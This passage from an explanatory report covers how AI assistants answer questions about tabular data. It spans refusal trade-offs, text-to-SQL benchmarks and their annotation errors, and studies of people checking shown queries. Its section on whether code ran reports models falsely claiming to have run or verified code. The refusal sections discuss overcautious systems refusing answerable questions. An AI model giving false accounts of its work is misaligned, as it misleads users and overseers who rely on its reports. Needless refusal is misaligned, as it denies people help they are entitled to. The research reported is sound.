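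An assistant that refused every question would never report an unsupported figure, but it would be useless. *TrustDABench* guards against blanket refusals by requiring the right reason for each refusal. It is less clear how well the benchmark detects a model that is only overcautious. GPT-5.5 refused most often and came sixth of eight on the rearranged data. It may have refused some questions it should have answered, but ordinary mistakes could also explain its rank.

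*MARO* (2026) measured the trade-off more directly, though on questions about Korean policy reports instead of tables. Each run had 90 questions that the reports could answer and 10 that they couldn't. One system refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals were mistakes. Another system never clearly refused, but usually acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information. It scored higher than the first on the answerable questions, but over all 100 its lead shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance. With only 10 unanswerable questions per run, the refusal rates are rough estimates.

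Which system is better depends on how common unanswerable questions are and how much each error costs. Let u be the share of questions that the data can't answer, and f the share of answerable questions that a cautious system refuses. Suppose the cautious system catches every unanswerable question and its rival catches none. If an unsupported answer costs w and a needless refusal costs r, the cautious system is better when

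w ÷ r > f(1 − u) ÷ u

With f = 20% and u = 10%, as in the policy test, the right-hand side is 1.8. An unsupported answer therefore has to be only about twice as harmful as a needless refusal for the cautious system to be the better choice, which is plausible for a sales figure in a report to investors. If only 1% of questions are unanswerable, the required ratio rises to about 20, and for everyday questions the cautious system would mostly be a nuisance. A clarifying question lowers r, because answering "which entry for order 6 is right?" takes the manager less time than doing the sum without help.

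A fair test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case in which an agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act, so an agent can't do well by always acting or always holding back.

It may be possible to reduce both errors at once. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes a small detector that uses a language model's internal activity to flag questions the model shouldn't answer, mainly questions to databases. The detector's average F1, which combines the precision and recall of its flags, was about 88% to 89% on four test sets with two small models. If precision and recall were equal, roughly one flag in nine would be needless and one unanswerable question in nine would go unflagged. According to the same paper, asking a model in its prompt to refuse is less dependable because the result depends on the wording.

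These results may not carry over to contradictions inside the data. A system that turns questions into SQL typically works from the question and the column names. From these, it could learn that a table without a status column can't answer a question about refunds, but it couldn't detect that two rows for order 6 contradict each other.

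## Having a program compute the figure

When the data contains the answer, the surest way to avoid misreading or miscalculating is to have a program read the cells and do the arithmetic. The model sends a query or Python code as a tool call, receives a result or an error message, then makes another call or writes its answer. For November revenue net of refunds, the model only has to turn the returned 140 into "$140,000".

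### From word problems to data files

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the approach its name, program-aided language models. The usual method at the time was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in sentences and does the sums in its own text. Gao and colleagues had the model write its reasoning as Python instead. They showed it a few worked examples, each a question followed by a short program with no final answer. The model then wrote a program for a new question, a Python interpreter ran it, and the output was the answer. For the manager's question, such a program might be:

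```
order_3 = 50
order_5 = 30
order_6 = 60
answer = order_3 + order_5 + order_6
```

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the OpenAI model Codex solved 65.6% with chain of thought and 72.0% when it wrote Python programs to compute the answers. The gap grew when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought then solved only about 23%, while programs still solved about 61%. In 16 of the 25 problems the researchers examined, the chain of thought was almost identical with the small number and the large one, so the model had usually set up the problem correctly but made arithmetic errors. Python handles numbers of this size exactly, so most of the remaining failures must have come from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

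In the program above, the model still copies 50, 30 and 60 out of the question and could misread one of them. Today's agents can write code that reads the numbers directly from the file, which removes that risk. They also run code repeatedly. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, though they noted that a model could see partial results and continue from there. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (a report on the models' abilities and safety tests), OpenAI described them as using Python while they reason.

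In another change since 2022, an assistant now reads the program's output and writes a sentence from it, whereas the output itself used to be the final answer. This adds a risk that the figure in the sentence will differ from the one the program computed.

### Errors that run without a warning

Even with execution, the model chooses the rows and columns, and the database runs a wrong choice exactly as it runs a right one. The simplest mistake is to leave out a condition:

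```
SELECT SUM(revenue) FROM orders
WHERE month = 'Nov';
```

This query returns 160 because it includes the refunded order 4. It is valid SQL and would be correct for gross revenue.

Now suppose the company also keeps a table of shipments with one row per parcel, and order 6 went out in two parcels:

| Parcel | Order |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 6 |
| D | 6 |

The manager asks for November revenue net of refunds from orders that have shipped. All three paid orders have shipped, so the answer is still $140,000. To find out which orders shipped, the model joins the two tables, which means matching each order with its rows in the shipments table. (The query calls the order number `order_id`, because "order" is a reserved word in SQL.)

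```
SELECT SUM(orders.revenue)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.month = 'Nov' AND orders.status = 'paid';
```

A join produces one row for every match. Order 6 has two matches, so the database adds 50 + 30 + 60 + 60 and returns 200. Both conditions and the data in both tables are correct. To avoid the error, the model has to treat each row in the shipments table as a parcel, not an order.

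Replacing the join with the condition `order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments)` gives 140, because the query then only tests whether an order has any shipment. Changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.revenue)` also gives 140, but only because the orders' revenues all differ. It adds each different amount once, so two orders with the same revenue would be counted as one.

Empty cells can make an average misleading. Suppose the orders table gains a column for delivery time. Orders 3, 4 and 5 took 2, 3 and 4 days, and the cell for order 6 is empty because its second parcel hasn't arrived. SQL's average function and pandas, the usual Python library for tables, both skip empty cells, so the result is 3 days. That is the average for completed deliveries, but the manager may have wanted to know how long customers wait. If order 6 ends up taking 23 days, the November average will be 8. The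 slowest deliveries are the most likely to be missing, so an average like this tends to be too low.

Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the average delivery time in a file of 40 orders. The code ran without errors and gave 2.6 days, but it had counted from the day each parcel shipped. The average from the order date was 6.09 days. Both averages leave out 18 orders with no delivery date. In another of Rosidi's files, on Olympic athletes, an empty cell in the medal column meant that the athlete hadn't won a medal. How to treat an empty cell depends on what it means in that column, and the code gives no error if it treats the cell wrongly.

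Sometimes a query needs a condition that isn't in the database. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies whose business rules are in separate documents. In one example, a glossary explains that status code 4 marks a voided order, and in another, a memo excludes sales with a staff discount from revenue. Models that saw only the structure of the database failed on these tasks. Retrieving a single document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting the model search in several steps added another 12 to 20. If the orders table had "4" in place of "refunded", the manager's assistant would need a glossary too.

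One possible safeguard is to run several versions of a query and compare the results. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that produces up to 32 candidate queries per question, runs them and groups them by result. A second component scores how well each query fits the question. If the best group scores well above the next one, the small model answers. Otherwise the question goes to a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5. For the manager's question, one group might return 140 and another 160, and similar scores for the two would mean it was unclear how to treat refunds.

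On 227 new questions, the small model alone was right 64% of the time. On the roughly 45% of questions where it was confident enough to keep its answer, it was right 96% of the time. Comparing candidates can't help when they all make the same mistake, as they might if the refund rule were in a memo the model hadn't seen.

### Accuracy in 2026

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a database query. Researchers usually measure performance by execution accuracy, which counts the model's query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

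One of the main benchmarks is BIRD, which has 12,751 questions on 95 databases. Data engineers and database students answered 92.96% correctly, according to BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Another is Spider 2.0, whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns and whose queries can run past 100 lines. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports the top leaderboard scores as of September 24, 2026: 82.4% on BIRD and 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 with 547 questions. The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 23.8% when it was released.

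These scores are for whole systems, and the software around the model makes a large difference. The benchmark's official page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, lists three systems that use Claude 4 Sonnet, with scores of 26%, 38% and 61%. A top score is therefore a poor guide to how well an ordinary assistant would answer the same questions, even if it uses the same model.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. When Memon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the question and the name of the database, it reproduced between 48% and 92% of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark. But memory doesn't seem to explain its accuracy when it can use the database. After the researchers renamed every table and column and reworded the questions, Opus 5.5 scored 73% on the questions that the small model had passed on, compared with 72% before. It also got 97% right on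 the 227 new questions, which use databases published after its training data ended. Those questions are easier than BIRD's, where it scored 77% on a set of 796.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the right data among all of a company's tables. Tomitsuka and colleagues simulated a food delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and set 210 tasks such as forecasting costs and banning fraudulent accounts. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of the tasks. Many of the tasks involve more than reporting a figure, but a common failure was analyzing the wrong quantity. The same mistake can make a query that runs without errors return 160 instead of 140.

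In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, the best agent answered 57% of questions correctly on a single attempt. About 90% of wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and few from choosing the wrong data. The researchers deliberately made the data messy. In a column of contract amounts, one row might contain "1.5M" and another "one million five hundred thousand dollars". The agents nearly always used fixed patterns to extract values from text, and a pattern that recognizes only some of the formats can drop the other rows without raising an error.

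### Errors in the answer keys

All the text-to-SQL scores depend on reference queries that people wrote. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an AI agent test each reference query against its database. SQL experts then reviewed everything it flagged and looked for similar cases. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%) with public reference queries.

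Some of these are the same silent errors that models make. Five of the BIRD queries about schools lack a condition that separates schools from school districts, because the documentation marked the relevant column as not useful. In four of the Spider queries, a join or a similar operation multiplies the rows. Another query searches for weather data with latitude and longitude swapped. BIRD's annotators worked independently in pairs and an expert reviewed their work afterward, yet errors remained, so a manager glancing at a query could easily miss them too.

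The error rates don't mean that half of the reference answers are wrong numbers. Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions, which make up 30% of the flawed BIRD examples. A wrong query can also return the right result. In the orders table, both of South's November orders were paid, so a query for South's net revenue that ignores refunds still returns 90, and a benchmark would mark it correct. When the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, they had to change the data for six of them so that wrong queries would return wrong results.

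In that sample, 48 questions needed correction. Jin and Zhu then retested 16 open-source systems on the corrected questions. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the system in second place fell to eleventh. The new ranking correlated only weakly (0.32) with the original. Replacing the reference query alone turned 12 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right. In five of those cases, the original annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates from a count.

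Spider 2.0's maintainers revised their reference queries in October 2025. Jin and Zhu audited an earlier version, so the current top score of 96.7% may be based on a more accurate answer key. Small differences between leading systems still mean little. A system can also gain points by learning the answer key's unstated conventions. For seven of the Spider questions, an answer was marked correct only if it stripped out quotation marks, although this requirement was not in the questions.

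### Checking claims against millions of rows

A person may also start with a figure, perhaps from a speech or a colleague's report, and want to know whether the data supports it. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 53,368 claims about 80 databases. A database can entail a claim, contradict it or contain too little information to judge it. For example, the orders table entails "net revenue rose from October to November", contradicts "North earned more than South in November, net of refunds" and contains too little information to judge "most refunds were due to late delivery".

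The researchers took questions from BIRD whose answers combine many rows, ran the reference queries and had GPT-5 write true and false claims from the results. GPT-5 also wrote claims that the database couldn't settle, because they concerned something outside the data, a hypothetical event or a matter of opinion. Three judge models from other companies checked the claims, which removed about 14%. On average, a claim's database has 11 tables and 4.6 million rows. As text, that would be about 110 million tokens, far too many for a model's input, so each model could call a SQL tool up to 20 times.

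Of the 30 models tested, 17 got less than 55% right on a test set of about 1,000 claims, where guessing would give 33%. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of undecidable claims it recognized | Share of its "not enough information" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67.3% | 96.2% |
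| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 86.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 10.7% | 67.9% |

Without the database tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was only 36.7%, so it wasn't relying on memory. The three most accurate models rarely abstained without reason, but they gave a firm verdict on 22% to 33% of the claims the data couldn't settle. Qwen3 8B instead abstained on many claims it could have checked.

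Even so, these models admitted a lack of evidence far more often than the ones in *TrustDABench*, where the best refusal score was 24%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. ClaimDB offers "not enough information" as one of three possible verdicts, and its undecidable claims involve opinions or subjects missing from the database. A model can recognize many of these claims from their wording and the column names, without having to find a flaw in the data.

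When the models reached a wrong verdict, they usually got no error message. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 93% and 99% of queries ran and returned results, and the few that failed were spread evenly across right and wrong verdicts. The most accurate models typically made four to eight calls per claim. Accuracy was lower in longer sessions, which may be because a single careless query can fill the input with hundreds of thousands of tokens, or because hard claims take more calls.

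GPT-5 mini also rejected about a quarter of the true claims, nearly always labeling them contradicted. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because GPT-5 wrote the "true" claims from the results of BIRD's reference queries, and a wrong query could lead to a false claim. Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge that they inherit BIRD's errors, and they drew their test claims from the part of BIRD that other researchers had done the most to clean up. But Jin and Zhu found errors in over half the examples in a subset of that same part. One of ClaimDB's illustrations equates grades 1 to 12 with K-12, which includes kindergarten, and the audit lists this confusion among BIRD's errors.

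All of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

### Whether the program ran at all

An assistant that can run code doesn't always do so, and it can write "I ran the query" either way. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied such claims in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). The version of o3 it tested had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run Python. In one conversation, o3 gave a number and wrote that a program had confirmed it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 wrote that it had miscopied the number from the program's output. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop.

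Transluce offers two possible reasons. Training that rewards a correct final answer may do little to discourage a false account of how the model reached it. Also, o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had got a figure, it had to make up a plausible explanation or admit that it didn't know.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behavior in o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. In their example, the user asks for the result of some code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have finished tasks like this when they aren't able to do them. With most models, it is hard to tell whether such a claim is a confused guess or deliberate. Halstead and Westover argue that o3-mini's written reasoning frequently shows intent to deceive, which would make the claim a lie even if honesty depends on belief.

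There is some evidence on how common deception is in ordinary use, though it isn't specific to running code. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that an automatic monitor, which read models' reasoning in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. False claims about tools were only one of the behaviors it looked for. The problem has continued in 2026, as with the agents that reported ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine.

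A model's claim to have checked a figure is equally weak evidence. Rosidi gave the model its own answers back, warned it that they were going to executives, and told it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backward. In another, it made up a correction that turned a right answer into a wrong one. This was an informal test on three small files, but it shows that a model can call a figure verified when any sound check would reject it.

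Whether code ran is easy to establish from outside the model. The software that runs it can record each request, the time and the result. The model can write whatever it likes in its answer, but it can't add a query to that record without making a real call. Suppose the manager reads "I ran the query, and net revenue was $140,000." The log might contain any of the following:

| Log | What it establishes |
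|---|---|
| No query | The model didn't run anything, although the figure is right |
| A query without the status condition, result 160 | The model ran a query, but the figure didn't come from it |
| A query with both conditions, result 140 | The model ran the query and reported its result |

This works only if the agent can't edit the log. An agent that can write files can create a results file without running the experiment, so the file alone doesn't prove that the experiment took place. The log also has to cover every way the agent can run code. Memon and colleagues, whose agent had general file and command tools as well as a database tool, scanned every transcript for attempts to reach anything outside the test environment.

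A log can show that a query ran and returned 160, which may make the manager trust the figure more. But someone still has to read the query and notice that it doesn't account for refunds.

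## Showing the reader the query or code

A shown query is the query or code behind a figure, displayed to the reader. For the manager's question, the faulty query, which returns 160, is the same as the correct one, which returns 140, except that it lacks `AND status = 'paid'`. The table, column and month in the faulty query are all correct, so a manager who sees only that query has to remember that "net of refunds" requires a condition on refunds and notice that it is missing.

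The missing condition on status is four words long, counting the equals sign, and wrong queries often differ this little from right ones. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared 304 wrong queries from a system built on GPT-4 with the correct versions, and 58 of them (19%) differed by a single word.

Reading a query answers some questions about a figure and leaves others open:

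| Part of the query | What the reader can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| `SUM(revenue)` | The database adds up the revenue column | Whether revenue is before or after tax |
| `WHERE month = 'Nov'` | Only November rows count | Whether that is the month of the order or of the payment |
| `AND status = 'paid'` | Refunded orders don't count | Whether a partly refunded order is also marked "paid" |
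| `GROUP BY region` | Each region gets its own total | Whether the region is the customer's or the warehouse's |

The sentence in the answer can also give a correct result the wrong label. The reader can't catch this error from the query alone and has to compare the query, the result and the sentence.

### How analysts check

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people at a large software company check analyses that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had produced from real datasets. All of them had experience in data analysis, but 13 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. Each had about 40 minutes and could see a plain-language explanation, the Python code with its comments, and tables of the data at each stage. They couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions, but they knew it could be wrong because a practice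 task had contained an error.

In 41 of 52 checks, the analyst began with what the AI had done. In 17 of the 31 cases where analysts had noticed an issue but not yet confirmed an error, they went to the data tables next. For example, one analyst saw that a list of top-rated Nivea products left out a brand called "Nivea Men", and filtered the original table to check.

Of the 52 checks, 39 were of faulty analyses. The appendix lists the steps of each check, and in 10 of those 39 the analyst reached a verdict without noticing any issue. The number of missed errors may be higher, since an analyst can also notice an issue that isn't the real one. The missed errors included these:

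- The question was how many items bought in November went back to the seller. The AI counted units, but the goal was the number of different products. Two of four analysts noticed nothing. One of them had used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect, so the wrong result matched.
- The question was which time of day was cheapest for flying to Chennai. The AI took the lowest single fare when it should have averaged the fares for each time of day first. Three of six analysts noticed nothing.
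- The AI inverted a table of percentages, so that they added up to 100 in the wrong direction. Two of five analysts reached a verdict without noticing. One was a finance manager who had wanted to check that the percentages came to 100%.

The missing average is the same kind of error as the missing refund condition, because each step in the code looks reasonable. One analyst caught the missing average after working out on their own which steps the answer needed. The manager could do the same by writing down "November, no refunds, add revenue" before opening the query.

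In another analysis, the AI took a column named "2021" for each hotel's rank in that year, when it was only a flag. A reader can't see this mistake from code that uses the column. But the AI had written that it was "assuming" the column held the rank, and five of the six analysts who checked the analysis noticed an issue. Gu and colleagues observed that people often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions about the data, though it didn't always do so.

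Programming background affected how people checked the AI's analysis. Two software engineers turned to the code, and one of them compared the task to a code review. Several analysts who didn't know Python could still follow the code because they knew SQL or another language for handling data. One with no Python experience planned the analysis in SQL and compared that plan with the AI's explanation and comments. Others lost confidence when they couldn't follow the code, and two preferred the explanation.

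The effect of the analysts' background on the outcome is less clear. According to the appendix, analysts who were very comfortable with code noticed nothing before their verdict in 3 of 18 checks of faulty analyses, compared with 7 of 21 for the other analysts. Chance could easily explain the difference. Gu and colleagues conclude that a reader doesn't need to know Python but does need to understand common operations such as filtering, merging and averaging.

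### Readers who know SQL

If the main obstacle were that people can't read code, those who know SQL should do well when shown the query. For *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten used a commercial tool, built on GPT-4o, that turned their questions into SQL. They could always see the query and edit it before running it. The other ten wrote their own SQL.

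People with the tool were faster, averaging about 7 minutes per question against 10.5 for those who wrote SQL by hand. The researchers' preferred estimate of the time saved is 31%. But the tool users got only 46% of the questions right, compared with 64% for the other group. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant for whom the tool timed out on 11 questions. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

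Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten submitted a query with the condition `'%Adam%'`, in which each percent sign stands for any text. The query also matched people with the surname Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21. All four had the percent signs on their screens and the skills to understand them.

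Whether users sounded satisfied was a poor guide to whether they were right. The four tool users with usable think-aloud recordings got 57% of questions right when they made a positive remark while working and 38% when they didn't, a difference well within chance. People who had written their own SQL were right about two-thirds of the time whether or not they sounded pleased.

The study has limits beyond its size. Every question came with a hint naming the columns to use, which real users don't get, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A better model would write fewer wrong queries, but the remaining ones would be no easier to spot.

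Outside experiments, people seem to check even less systematically. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each account described one task and how the researcher had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Some researchers may have done more than they wrote down. Still, running the code is a weak check of a figure, because the query that returns 160 runs without error.

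The researchers also rated their confidence in their own checking. This confidence was not reliably related to the checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. People who struggle to spot a bad query may therefore also be the most inclined to accept it.

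### Explaining the query in steps

Several research groups have tried to make queries easier to check by explaining them. Ning and colleagues compared three such methods with plain SQL. Their 26 participants came from a university. Nine were SQL novices, ten had intermediate skills and seven were experienced. Everyone had 45 minutes to repair as many wrong queries as possible, and they averaged 22. The software assigned one of four methods to each query at random:

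| Method | Repaired correctly | Average time | Time on easy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the SQL directly | 55% | 110 s | 32 s |
| Step-by-step explanation with the result of each step | 56% | 111 s | 56 s |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 s | 79 s |
| Dialogue with a chatbot | 53% | 129 s | 96 s |

The times cover correct repairs only. Neither accuracy nor overall time differed significantly between the methods. On easy queries, the explanations slowed people down.

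People still liked the step-by-step explanation. Half of the 26 participants ranked it the most useful, while 16 ranked the chatbot last. Novices used the steps for 86% of the queries that offered them, and experienced users for 53%. One experienced user found the steps redundant because most errors were visible at first glance. Participants mostly thought the steps helped them find errors, but half thought the steps were no use for repairing them. For example, they could use the drop-down menus to replace a wrong column but not to add a missing condition. Because every query was wrong, the study doesn't measure how well people can tell a wrong query from a right one.

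SQLucid (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that lets the reader repair a query by editing its explanation. It lists the query's steps in English. Pointing at a column name highlights that column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the data after that step. The reader can rewrite a wrong step in ordinary words or add a missing one, and a model then updates the SQL.

Thirty students tried SQLucid and two rival tools, one with a step-by-step explanation and drop-down menus and the other with multiple-choice questions. Fifteen had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and five were fluent. They had 10 minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks:

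| Tool | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |
| Steps with menus | 5.4 | 67% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 3.0 | 56% |

All three tools used the same underlying model, and its first query was right about half the time, so people using SQLucid caught and fixed many of the errors. But they accepted a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they completed, while rating their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 on average. Tian and colleagues didn't include a group that worked with plain SQL, so the study doesn't establish that SQLucid is better than showing the query to people who can read SQL.

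A smaller test with eight people examined which features mattered. Participants got 81.6% of completed tasks right with the English steps alone, and 84.3% with the highlighting and the result of each step added. The extra features made more difference to speed, raising the number of completed tasks from 4.9 to 6.4.

Both of these methods explain a query after a model has written it. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, instead split the question before any SQL exists. Their method, Plan-of-SQLs, has a model plan the answer as a series of small steps in English, each with at most one condition on one column. The model then turns each step into its own query, and a database runs the queries in order, each on the output of the one before. For the manager's question, the plan might be:

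1. Keep the orders from November. (Orders 3, 4, 5 and 6 remain.)
2. Keep the orders with the status "paid". (Orders 3, 5 and 6 remain.)
3. Add up the revenue. (The result is 140.)

The reader sees the table after each step, with the cells that met the condition shown in green. If the plan left out the second step, order 4 would still be in the table just before the sum, with "refunded" beside it. This makes a missing condition easier to notice, at least when the table is short enough to read.

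Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanations on 32 computer science students, who gave about 800 responses. Each student saw a table, a statement about it and an explanation, and had to predict whether the model had judged the statement true or false. They were right 93.0% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 83.7% with a single SQL query. With two other methods, they were right 86.5% and 84.3% of the time.

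However, predicting an answer is easier than checking it. Someone who reads the query without the refund condition can correctly predict that it returns 160 without wondering whether 160 is right. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations help to catch wrong answers, but only with three GPT models as judges. The models judged the answers correctly 72% to 77% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and 50% to 56% with a single query. This is encouraging, but the difference could be larger or smaller for people.

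There is more direct evidence on people from a different subject. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school math problems. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats, and nine of the ten contained a planted error:

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
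|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines resembling code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students were significantly more accurate with each interactive format than with plain text. The differences in accuracy among the three interactive formats could be chance, as could the differences in time between any two formats. The first column needs caution because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Finding the wrong step by luck is harder, and the formats ranked in the same order on that measure. The results suggest that breaking up an explanation helps people find errors, but the study used math problems, so this may not hold for data with misleading column names or 5,000 rows.

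### Readers who cannot read code

Most people who ask for a sales figure can't read SQL, so showing them the query may look like a guarantee they can't check. The usual reply is that they don't need to read SQL if the software explains the query in plain steps.

SQLucid's results support the reply. Students who had never used SQL got 5.4 out of 8 tasks right and fluent users got 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The study by Ning and colleagues found no improvement, but its participants had to repair the SQL as well as find the error. The manager only has to notice that a step is wrong or missing and tell the assistant, so that result may not count against the reply.

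A manager reading plain steps may even check the query better than an outside expert would. The manager knows that refunds matter and that some customers return only part of an order. An SQL expert who doesn't know the company could read the query fluently and still approve the 160. The mistakes with "Adam" and with the cheapest flights suggest that much of the difficulty lies in comparing the query with the question, which the reader still has to do when the query is translated into English.

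Plain steps are not enough on their own. People using SQLucid still accepted wrong queries, even though they were students in a study with nothing to do but check. A step like "Keep the records where status is paid" also leaves "paid" as unclear as the SQL does. An assistant can help by stating its assumptions, as in "I treated partly refunded orders as paid." It also makes sense to keep the query available for people who read code, since they repaired easy queries fastest by editing them directly. Users who knew SQL asked for a button that reveals the query, and SQLucid's designers added one.

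### When the model writes the explanation

The case for plain steps assumes they describe the query that ran. SQLucid ensures this by translating the SQL into English with fixed grammar rules instead of a language model. For the query that returns 160, its explanation would be roughly "In table orders. Keep the records where month is Nov. Return the sum of revenue." The explanation doesn't mention refunds because the query doesn't, so the manager has a chance to notice the omission.

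In chat assistants, the model that wrote the code usually writes the explanation too. Because it also has the manager's question, it may describe what the manager asked for instead of what the code does: "I added up the revenue from paid November orders." If the query has no condition on status, this sentence is false, and a manager who relies on it will trust the figure of 160 more than before. In one analysis that Gu and colleagues used, the AI mentioned that some movie budgets had bad values, but its calculation didn't handle them properly.

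A reader who knows some code can compare the explanation with the query, and several of the analysts did so. For everyone else, the explanation is another statement by the model that they can't check. Tian and colleagues note that a developer could replace their grammar rules with a model such as GPT-4. That would probably produce smoother English, but the explanation might no longer match the query.

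Plan-of-SQLs falls between the two. A model writes the steps in English and can still mistranslate one into SQL, but each step is small, and the highlighted table after it comes from the query that ran. If the step is "keep the paid orders" and a refunded order is still in the table, the reader can see the mismatch. Judge models did worse with explanations that a model wrote after it had already answered. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this largely to explanations that didn't reflect how the model had reached its answer.

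Their own system has a similar gap. If a query fails to run, a language model answers the question directly, which happened for 3% of the questions in one test set and 14% in another. The steps then no longer account for the answer, and honesty would require the interface to show the reader that.

Translating SQL by rule is feasible because a query consists of a few standard clauses. Python is much less restricted, so a rule-based explanation of an arbitrary program would be harder to produce and probably harder to read. An assistant that works in Python can still show the tables its code produced at each stage, and ordinary software can summarize them without the model.

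But readers need to know which parts of the screen come from the model. Three of the analysts Gu and colleagues watched put little trust in the data tables and summaries because they couldn't tell where these came from. Ordinary software had calculated the summaries, so they were more dependable than the model's explanation beside them.

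## Citing cells and letting software insert the value

Even when a database does the arithmetic, the model usually writes the final sentence, and it could turn the 140 it receives into "$150,000".

Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, tested this last step on its own, using a commercial travel assistant. Hoang saved the results of real flight searches and had the assistant present them under a fixed instruction, so that it had nothing to work out. The 200 trials covered 50 searches and four ways of delivering the results. In three of these, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON or in a JSON layout that the software enforced. In each of the three, 11% to 13% of cells were wrong, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Enforcing the layout didn't help overall, because a layout determines which fields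 a record has but not their values.

In the fourth setup, ordinary software sent the flight records straight to the screen, next to the model's text. No cells were wrong, and the results arrived in about a quarter of the time the Markdown tables took.

The 11% to 13% error rate is over a hundred times the rate for plain copying in the leaderboard study. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because under Hoang's rule a table with the wrong number of rows scores zero. A list that is one flight short therefore counts as wrong in every cell.

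The perfect score for direct delivery follows from its design. The test compares the cells on the screen with the records that the search returned, and the software copies those records unchanged, so only a bug could make the two differ. The score is therefore no evidence that the search returned the right records. If a query leaves out the refund condition, direct delivery will still display the resulting 160 exactly.

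### Longer tables, more errors

A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two versions of the assistant over whole conversations. In one, the model received all the flights and rewrote the table whenever the user narrowed the search. In the other, the flights stayed in the software. There, the model only turned a request such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings, and the software applied the filter and displayed the rows.

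Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 24 scripted conversations, each repeated three times, direct delivery got 92.3% of replies completely right and the rewriting model got 45.7%. With partial credit for tables of the wrong length, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%. The strict score suits this task better because travelers can't book a flight they aren't shown.

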